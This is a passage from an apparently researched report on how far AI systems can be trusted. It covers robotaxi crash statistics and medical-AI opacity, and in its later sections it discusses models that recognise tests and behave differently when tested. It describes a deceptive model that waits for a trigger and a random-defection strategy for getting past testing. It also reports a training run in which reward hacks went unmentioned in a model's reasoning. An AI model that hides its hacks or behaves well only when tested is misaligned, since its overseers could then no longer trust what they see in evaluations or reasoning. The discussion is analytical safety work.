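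Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance. The record also combines many versions of the software, while the 3/n rule assumes an unchanging system. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

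On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. Six days earlier, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May. The department then imposed restrictions, and Waymo made corrections and paused freeway rides nationwide. It began restoring the rides in late July. After the ban it paused them nationwide again, but its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

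The department's spokesman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), said that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The crash record excludes freeways, so it doesn't contradict the ban. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison, so both its crash rates and the human ones cover only city streets. Cars travel much faster on freeways, and a mistake near a road crew can easily kill someone. The 82% reduction on city streets is therefore weak evidence about how Waymo's cars behave at a freeway closure.

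Even a record that included freeways could have missed the problem, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury rate. If one such entry in a hundred kills a worker, there is a 97% chance that nobody has died after three entries. A regulator that counts entries can act much earlier than one that counts deaths, because it has many more events to observe.

Errors in a fleet also tend to occur together. When a tired driver misses a warning sign, the next driver will probably see it, but cars that run the same software are likely to share the same weakness. Three of them entered the same closure. The average number of crashes per million miles doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or in groups.

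### Should regulators judge by the average?

The case for judging by the average is that every injury counts, whether a person or a computer was driving. At Waymo's published rates, moving a million miles of city driving from its cars to average human drivers would lead to about three more injury crashes. The people the cars protect never find out, while incidents such as a robotaxi among construction workers are widely reported. A regulator that reacts to each alarming incident may therefore cause more harm than it prevents. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

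The size of the benefit depends on who would otherwise be driving. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, but a passenger who can't get a robotaxi may take a taxi driven by a sober professional. Waymo says no public data allow a good comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. The average also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

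There are other reasons not to rely on the average. The benefits and dangers may fall on different people. A road worker, for example, doesn't gain from a passenger's safer ride. Public trust can also depend on a single event. RAND warned that the backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, and the lives that better driverless cars might have saved would be lost. Reimer thinks that people expect machines to do better than humans, and that driverless cars must become "magnitudes safer" before their use expands.

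Waymo itself treats the average as only part of the evidence, and says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. Before releasing a new version of the software, it relies on a safety case that considers possible hazards and sets criteria for each. It then uses the statistics to check whether this process worked.

California's order is easier to defend than a complete ban. It leaves the cars on city streets, where there is good evidence that they reduce injuries, and removes them from roads where the evidence is thin and a specific failure recurred after an attempted fix. Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which more city miles wouldn't demonstrate. Under the 3/n rule, for example, the company would need about 30,000 successful encounters in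 a row with unchanged software to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 10,000 closures. It could run most of these in simulation, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated closures resembled real ones.

### Why recognising a test weakens the evidence

Waymo's cars drove their miles in real use, with passengers and in traffic. Developers of language models rely much more on tests run before release. If a model can recognise these tests, it may behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Its score would then no longer estimate its failure rate in use.

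The 3/n rule shows how quickly the evidence weakens. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails at a rate b. If it recognises a share r of the tests and n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on b is about

3/(n × (1 − r))

With 1,000 tests and no recognition, the limit is 0.3%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the limit rises to 3%, and if it recognises 99%, to 30%. In effect, only the tests that the model doesn't recognise count. The developers usually don't know how many it recognises, so they can't tell whether 1,000, 100 or 10 of their tests count.

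Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a deceptive model that waits for a signal before it misbehaves. The signal might be a date after the end of training, or the solution to a famous mathematical challenge that was unsolved when the post was written. The model can easily check a published solution, but testers can't produce one in advance, so the model could pass every test they were able to construct.

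The post also shows how much testing protects developers if the model can't tell tests from use. Suppose a model's goal is to misbehave at least once after release, but its developers will reject it if they see a single failure in testing. Its best strategy is then to misbehave at random with a small probability. With a million tests followed by 10,000 uses, a model that chooses this probability optimally and passes the tests has only about a 1% chance of misbehaving in use. A model that recognises every test can pass them all and then misbehave at any point after release.

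These are thought experiments, but research from 2026 suggests that both parts of the problem are real. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, some models recognised that they were being tested, and o3 broke a promise almost ten times as often in one case as in another, depending on what it had learned about its grader. Developers therefore can't assume that behaviour stays the same when grading stops. The result doesn't show that models behave worse whenever they think nobody is grading them, since o3 had learned about a grader in both cases.

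It is less clear how often models recognise tests. Claude Opus 4.8 showed awareness of a grader about 5% of the time in training. If models recognised safety tests at the same rate, and Anthropic's monitoring caught every case, about 950 of 1,000 tests would still count as evidence. However, training episodes aren't safety tests, and a model may recognise a test without showing the signs that Anthropic monitors for. Models may also recognise tests more often as they become more capable, which would make the same score on an old test weaker evidence.

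Developers can reduce the problem by using real past requests as tests, or by checking a random sample of the system's work after release. Buhl and colleagues' proposal goes furthest. It would use debates to grade every action in use, as in training, which leaves the agent less reason to behave differently. A bad grade leads to the research agent being retrained before its errors add up to serious harm, but the valve controller would get its bad grade after the gas had escaped.

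## Do people need to understand a system that performs well?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have long prescribed lithium without knowing why it steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI by the same standard. If careful tests show that an opaque system diagnoses patients more accurately than the alternatives, hospitals have good reason to use it, even if nobody can explain its diagnoses.

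London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the forces and materials involved. Doctors know much less about the body, and plausible explanations have often misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Only a series of trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer more often than those who didn't.

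Preferring systems that people can understand may lead to deaths. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 tumours and one that doctors can understand finds 90. A hospital that chooses the second system misses five more tumours in every hundred, so it needs evidence that understanding the system prevents at least as much other harm. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without such evidence.

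London doesn't think a high test score is enough. He thinks regulators should approve a system only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers should test it on several data sets and then in trials that compare patients' outcomes with those under standard care, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. He argues that such evidence about results can replace an account of how a system works, but few systems have evidence this good.

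Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that the comparison with drugs is weak because findings about a model's performance carry over to new settings less well than findings from drug trials. A pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a diagnostic model's output may depend on the make of camera or the way staff label their data. This is a reason to retest a model wherever it is used, and London would accept that. But a small hospital may have too few patients to retest it, and then it would help to know what the model's output depends on.

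### Can a reliable process justify belief?

London's position has a counterpart in the theory of knowledge. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to a person who can't access and check all the steps that would justify its result. By this definition most scientific computing is opaque to everyone, because no human could check so many steps. If justification required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing the results of their simulations.

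Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see without knowing how the eye works. In the same way, Durán and Formanek argue, a person may believe a computer's output if the process behind it is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: checking the program and comparing its results with the world, testing whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

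Durán's later work on machine learning, *Beyond transparency* (2025), sorts evidence of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and how a system copes with unfamiliar data. The second is scientific practice, which concerns whether the system's categories and assumptions fit what researchers know about the subject. The third is social and includes replication and open debate. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and an old one can lose its value when better ones appear.

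Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without a criminal conviction and the rest of people who were convicted or wanted. Durán puts the network's accuracy at about 95%. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that the pattern still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's two categories had no connection with research on either.

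A defender of performance could answer that the network would perform badly in real use. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and a city runs it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It flags 95 of the criminals and 495 innocent people, so about five out of six accusations are false. This is a good reason to reject the network, but somebody has to notice that the photographs did not represent the city. Durán's second type of evidence is meant to prompt that kind of question.

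Durán also uses the example to argue against transparency. A list of the facial measurements that led to the answer "criminal" would not justify that answer. That is true, but the list could help to refute the answer. If it showed that the network relied on the lighting or on people's collars, we could reject the answer without a second set of photographs. Durán accepts in a footnote that people might use explanations to find such problems.

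Computational reliabilism is hard to apply. Durán leaves open how much weight each indicator should get and what to do when they conflict, so two auditors could examine the same system and disagree. An outsider applying the indicators also needs records of how the developers built the system, to judge whether they chose their data well, consulted the right experts and tested for known failures. A company that keeps those records secret can't use this theory to defend an opaque model, even a very accurate one.

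### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) thinks that reliability is too low a standard, and that a system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Philosophers have long held that a justified belief can be true by luck. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time.

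A medical example is a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Suppose this model and one that looks only at the lungs are each right for 95% of a hospital's patients, and both are right about a particular patient. If the radiographer had placed that patient slightly lower, only the first model's answer might have changed. Vandenburgh uses a condition that philosophers call safety, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong, and the first model's answer fails this condition.

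Much of this is a demand for robustness, stated in philosophical terms. If patients' positions vary when the first model is in use, its risk on the true input distribution will include the resulting errors, and if they never vary, the weakness does no harm. The condition matters most when nobody knows what will change. For example, a new radiographer may position patients differently, and the model's good past record would not prevent errors on those images.

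Vandenburgh's standard also seems too strict for many decisions. Doctors often treat a dangerous infection before they know that the patient has it, because waiting would be worse, and a calibrated probability is enough for that. Vandenburgh's own Blue Bus example suggests that knowledge is needed more often for blaming someone than for deciding what to do. In the example, a bus has caused a crash, and one company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Most people think that a court shouldn't make the company pay on that evidence alone. But a safety inspector who could visit only one depot could reasonably use the same figure to choose that company's.

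*Beyond Accuracy*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how much a model's confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features, and calls this dependence the "Justification Deficit". In experiments on two benchmarks with known causal structure, high accuracy did not guarantee a low deficit, and standard training often achieved its accuracy by relying on such features. This agrees with the results on bird backgrounds and hospital markers.

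The measure depends on what counts as irrelevant. *Null importance* (2026) lists several senses in which a feature can matter: it may be associated with the outcome, add information that other features lack, improve a model's predictions, change what a fitted model outputs, or cause the outcome. A feature can matter in one sense but not another. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but a forecaster who ignores it will do worse, and using it doesn't make the forecast unjustified. A feature like this is useful as long as its connection with the outcome is stable. Researchers have to know how the data came about to distinguish it from a feature like the space above a patient's shoulders. Benchmark designers have this knowledge because they built the data, but hospitals usually lack it.

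### What can a track record replace?

People want transparency for different purposes, and a good record serves some of them better than others. One is finding errors. Tests at a second hospital would probably have shown that the Covid-19 model was less accurate there, but not why. Once researchers knew that the model relied on the space above the shoulders, a developer could crop the images. Knowing what a model relies on can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, as it did with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. That model's record on past patients could not have revealed the problem.

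Grote points out that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. With enough varied data, developers might build a model that does so without looking inside it. In medicine, though, privacy rules keep data sets small, and there are too many misleading features to remove them all. The tools for looking inside are also imperfect. Saliency maps, a common tool, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, but a map may highlight the lung without showing whether the model responded to an infection or to a flaw in the scan. According to Grote, saliency maps have also done badly in basic checks of whether they can be fooled.

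People need more than a system's performance record to contest a decision, because the record describes many cases and the person affected cares about one. Suppose a lender can prove that 95% of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted. Of every 1,000 people refused, 50 would have repaid, but none of them can use that figure to show it. If one was refused over a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name, she needs to learn that the debt was on her file and affected the decision. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the outcome, could show her that the lender would have approved her without the debt.

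A person appealing a model's decision doesn't need to check whether the model is reliable in general. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the two tasks. Evaluating reliability takes statistical training that most people lack, so it is a job for developers and the authorities that use the model. A track record is the right kind of evidence for that job, but it can't replace the explanation she needs for her appeal.

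An explanation of an AI system's decision doesn't have to reveal the model's inner workings. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that helping people understand why an algorithm's decision is correct serves fairness, trust and contestability better than opening the algorithm to inspection. For example, a lender could show an applicant, from her income and the size of the repayments, that she can't afford the loan, while publishing every number in its network might not help anyone.

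A good argument for a decision may have nothing to do with what caused it. If the network refused her because of her postcode, the calculation about her income would be correct but would hide the discrimination. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Bigdeli et al., 2025) discusses this risk as "fairwashing". An applicant who thinks the decision was mistaken can use a justification, but a regulator who suspects discrimination has to know what the system responded to, or at least test how its answers change with the postcode.

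People need to know what caused an error to decide who is to blame for it. They don't need to know this to arrange compensation. A hospital can agree to compensate patients for a model's errors without understanding the model, just as an employer can pay for a driver's accidents. But when a tumour is missed, the developer may have trained the model on mislabelled scans, the hospital may have used a scanner that the model's instructions excluded, or a doctor may have dismissed a correct alarm. People can't tell from the model's error rate which of these happened. Even if unsuitable scanners cause 80% of missed tumours, that doesn't prove that one caused this miss.

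Investigators need a log of which version ran, what it received, what it returned and what the doctor did next. Hospitals can record most of this even when a model is completely opaque. London's proposal to approve systems for specific tasks would also help, since a hospital that used a model for anything else would clearly be at fault. It is less clear what to expect of the doctor. Grote thinks doctors can fail in due diligence if they treat a patient based on a prediction without knowing the factors behind it. But doctors also rely on laboratory tests they couldn't explain in detail, and few people blame them when the test is well established.

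### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

London's dilemma arises only if the readable model is less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it often isn't, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age, blood pressure and test results, which are common in medicine. She argues that simple models usually do about as well as neural networks when the data is carefully prepared. People who can read a model can spot mistakes in the data and correct them, so the next version may be more accurate than an opaque one.

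The pneumonia project's neural networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression, which is a readable model. But Caruana and colleagues later built another readable model from the project's data that was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. The earlier gap therefore came from the limits of logistic regression rather than of readable models in general, so it doesn't count against Rudin's claim. Underspecification also makes her claim plausible, because when many different models score equally well, a simple one may be among them, though nothing guarantees it.

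Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Rudin cites studies in which researchers built interpretable parts into image networks with little loss of accuracy. Grote distinguishes this moderate approach from a strong one, which uses only simple models and may not be feasible for much of medicine. One example is a network that compares mammograms with earlier cases, imitating how radiologists reason. A radiologist can judge whether the comparison makes sense, although much of the network remains opaque.

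A model with a simple structure can still be too large for people to read. London notes that even a linear model or a list of rules can become too complex for people to step through. A score that adds up 500 laboratory values is simple in form, but no doctor could follow it during an appointment.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions until they have shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. This is reasonable for a risk score based on a table of records, because a simple model takes little work to build and may turn out to be just as accurate. The requirement is less useful for language models. No readable set of rules can write software or answer open-ended questions nearly as well, so developers could meet the requirement immediately without making their systems any less opaque.

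### Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A readable model may lead to better care even when it is less accurate. The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard made this argument in reply to London, pointing out that patients benefit from a diagnosis only if doctors use it well. People tend to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque, especially if they are experts themselves and have seen it make a mistake.

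Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. They follow a 95% accurate opaque model in 60% of cases, and a 92% accurate readable model in 90% of cases. If their choice of when to follow the model is unrelated to whether it is right, they will be correct in 89% of cases with the opaque model (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80%) and in about 91% with the readable one. If they followed both equally often, they would do better with the opaque model. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument therefore depends on how doctors behave, and they don't reject opaque systems. A trial that measured patients' outcomes under each model could show which works better, and London asks for trials of that kind.

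Following a model more often is an improvement only if the model is usually right when people follow it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, review research on whether people and AI systems do better together. They use a strict standard, called complementarity:

team's loss < the smaller of the human's loss and the AI's loss

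A growing number of studies have found that people with AI support do better than people alone. It has proved difficult for the two together to do better than either one alone, although they have done so in some studies.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor alone is right in 80. Working with the AI, the doctor corrects four of its ten errors but also replaces seven of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they are right in 87 cases, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. An explanation would help if it led the doctor to correct more of the ten errors or accept more of the 90 right answers. If it only made every answer more convincing, the doctor would accept them all, and the team would be right in 90 cases, the same as the AI alone.

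Explanations can help the users of an AI system or mislead them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an explanation that only approximates a model's reasoning can improve users' understanding of how it behaves and make doctors and AI more accurate together. But Grote cites many studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled clinicians, and Bigdeli and colleagues warn that explanations can mislead as well. The results on complementarity don't show whether explanations help, because they compare human-AI teams with people or AI systems working alone. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to give similar doctors the same AI answers with and without it.

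Ferrario and colleagues add that such comparisons should count the resources used, such as time. If doctors gain one percentage point in accuracy by studying each explanation for ten minutes, a busy clinic may do more good by seeing more patients. An average gain can also hide worse decisions for some groups of patients. Complementarity can be measured only after the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept the answer on the screen.

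### Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning appears to explain the answer. It is useful for finding errors only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer. A model can give a right answer with unfaithful reasoning, so a high score doesn't show that its reasoning is faithful.

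Training for correct answers could still make reasoning more faithful in some cases. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, the answer depends on them, so training that rewards right answers also rewards useful steps. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found written reasoning to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. This is reassuring for monitoring long calculations, but less so for detecting a decision to cheat, because a model may not need written steps to make one.

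A language model's reasoning can affect its answer, but the model may also write that reasoning after settling on the answer. *Reasoning or Rationalization* (2026) describes tests of LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, on checking factual claims. Most language models write from beginning to end, but a masked diffusion model fills in gaps anywhere in the text over several rounds, so researchers can fix one part and see what happens to the rest. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance, the model wrote a justification for the correct verdict in 44% of cases. Its accuracy was 97.1% when they supplied good justifications and 57.3% when they supplied corrupted ones, so the justification influenced the verdict. But when the model worked freely, it settled on a verdict within the first few rounds and wrote the justification afterwards. Models that write in order may behave differently.

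Training can also make reasoning less faithful. In 2026 Google found that, in one training run, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally been affecting what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small, and Google released no model from it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

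If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start the figures imply the following:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The hacks that the model mentioned fell by about 10% and the terms fell by 61%, so an overseer who counted either would have seen a decline. But total hacks increased, and unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. Clean reasoning had become a proxy target, and training improved it without improving the behaviour that the reasoning was supposed to reveal.

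Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run. The comparison also suggests that ordinary training on results didn't change how open the model was about its hacks, but it was small and the result may not hold in larger runs or with other kinds of reasoning.

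A developer who avoids such penalties still has to consider whether a model could hide its reasoning if something else led it to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

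## Have more capable models become more trustworthy?

Theorems can show what the best possible performance would guarantee, but developers usually want to know whether their next model will be more trustworthy than the last. Researchers study this trend by testing many models and checking whether the more capable ones also do better on honesty, fairness, robustness and other criteria. Capability here means performance across many tasks, from school mathematics to medical questions.

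### Correlating safety with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then looked for the weighted sum of the results on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and it served as each model's capability score:

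capability score = w₁ × (result on benchmark 1) + w₂ × (result on benchmark 2) + …

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, because models that did well on one usually did well on the others. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56 and the much larger Llama-3 70B scored 4.58.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, where a higher result always means a safer model. The correlation between the two rankings is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

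| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −37.3% |
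| Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA rank models much as another capability test would. The amount of computation used in training predicted ETHICS results almost as well as the capability score did. The weak correlations for bias may be chance. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 33%, positive or negative, about one time in ten, but one of at least 67% less than one time in a thousand. The result for sycophancy is therefore much harder to attribute to chance.

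About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer can raise scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. Someone who thinks performance is enough could still welcome the higher scores, since users benefit when a model stops repeating misconceptions, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They advise safety researchers to work on something else when a benchmark really measures a safety property and closely tracks capability, because better models will probably fix the problem anyway.

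That reply doesn't help with the negative correlations. A model that knows more biology can give more help to a doctor, but also to someone who wants to make a weapon. Here the danger comes from the greater capability itself, so developers have to remove the knowledge or control who can use it.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS tests knowledge, since a model passes by recognising that an act is wrong. The sycophancy test measures behaviour when a user has revealed a preferred answer. Suppose a user asks a model to check a sum and adds that the answer is surely 12. A weak model may agree because it can't do the sum, while a capable model may be able to work out that the answer is 15 and still agree. More knowledge makes an honest answer possible but doesn't guarantee it. Greater capability may even make sycophancy worse, because a more capable model is better at inferring what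 the user wants to hear.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge are likely to measure capability, but they warn against assuming that tests of behaviour never do. Their results on robustness against attack show how hard it is to guess which tests measure capability. Scores on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability. Scores on tests using three kinds of jailbreak, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, had correlations between −28% and −43%. A question written to fool an old model may just be hard for a new one, whereas a jailbreak exploits a model's tendency to comply.

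These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models specifically to resist some of these failures. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model was much more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. It attributed the improvement to new training techniques for robustness. So a newer model can do better on a criterion that had not improved with capability, but this doesn't show that greater capability caused the improvement.

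### Why two measures of calibration disagree

Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same general-knowledge questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They found a similar gap in image classifiers, where the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

The Brier score is the average squared loss that the lender's forecasts were judged by. Let c be the confidence a model states and p the share of answers with that confidence that are right. The score then has two parts:

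Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second depends on p, how often the model is right, regardless of the confidence it states, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% confidence, and another is right on 95% and always states 85%.

| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
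|---|---|---|
| Squared calibration error, (p − c)² | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second part, p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.0575 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |

The second model has a much better Brier score, although only the first is calibrated. The other measure is therefore more useful for a buyer who wants to know whether to believe a model's stated confidence. The Brier score can still be a good choice for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays roughly the same.

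Some of the training that makes models more useful has also made their calibration worse. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models, which have learned only to predict text.

### Fifteen agents over two years

More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

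Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, then checked the record of the agent's work for broken rules.

They computed 12 metrics from these runs. One of them, outcome consistency, is (2q − 1)² for a task with success rate q, so it falls quickly when an agent sometimes fails. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36 on that task. If it has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A benchmark that counts the best of several attempts makes such an agent look far more dependable than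 it is.

Two other metrics use the agent's stated confidence. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, computed within bands of similar confidence. The discrimination score is the AUC of that confidence, which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success.

Suppose an agent handles five requests. It succeeds on three, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and fails on two, with confidences of 70% and 50%. If we pair each success with each failure, the agent was more confident about the success in five of the six pairs, all except the success at 60% and the failure at 70%. Its discrimination score is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. If we treat the five requests as one band, its calibration score is 0.90, because its average confidence of 70% was 10 percentage points above its success rate of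 60%.

Now suppose its developer lowers every stated confidence by 10 points. Average confidence then equals the success rate, so the calibration score rises to 1. But the discrimination score stays at 0.83, because the order of the five confidences hasn't changed. An airline that passed the requests with the lowest confidence to its staff would choose the same ones as before.

Rabanser and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models:

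| Metric | What it measures | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate | Noticeably better |
| Compliance | How often the agent avoids breaking rules | Noticeably better |
| Robustness to faults | Accuracy when tools fail | Already close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy when instructions are rephrased | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
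| Discrimination | Whether confidence separates successes from failures | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result | Low throughout, with little improvement |

Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier measure of confidence. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. They leave safety out of the average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare but severe violation.

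The improvements are uneven. On τ-bench, most agents remained badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better. For most models on this benchmark, accepting only the most confident answers gave hardly better results than accepting answers at random. The newest models broke rules less often, and their violations were mostly not severe, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

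Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their behaviour varies more between runs. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

Part of the slow progress comes from how consistency is measured. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time scores 0.64 for consistency, while one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% therefore becomes less consistent, and its score recovers only when it succeeds much more often. Some models were more consistent on hard GAIA tasks than on easy ones, probably because they nearly always failed the hard ones. A low score at the middle stage means customers get inconsistent results today, but it doesn't show that further improvement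 won't help.

Poor benchmarks can also make a model look unreliable. On the full set of 50 airline tasks, most models seemed less well calibrated than on the 26 checked ones. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident counts as overconfident.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. GPT-4o, which judged whether the agents broke rules, is older than most of the models it judged. Newer models also differ from older ones in more than capability. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and rule-following, but can't confirm this because companies keep their methods secret. If they are right, the criteria that improved most were the ones developers worked on, rather than improving simply as a by-product of better task performance.

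How much inconsistency matters depends on the use. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can discard the bad ones, and someone looking for new ideas may want a different answer each time. But an airline that lets an AI agent issue refunds by itself needs two customers with the same claim to get the same decision.

### OpenAI's models of autumn 2026

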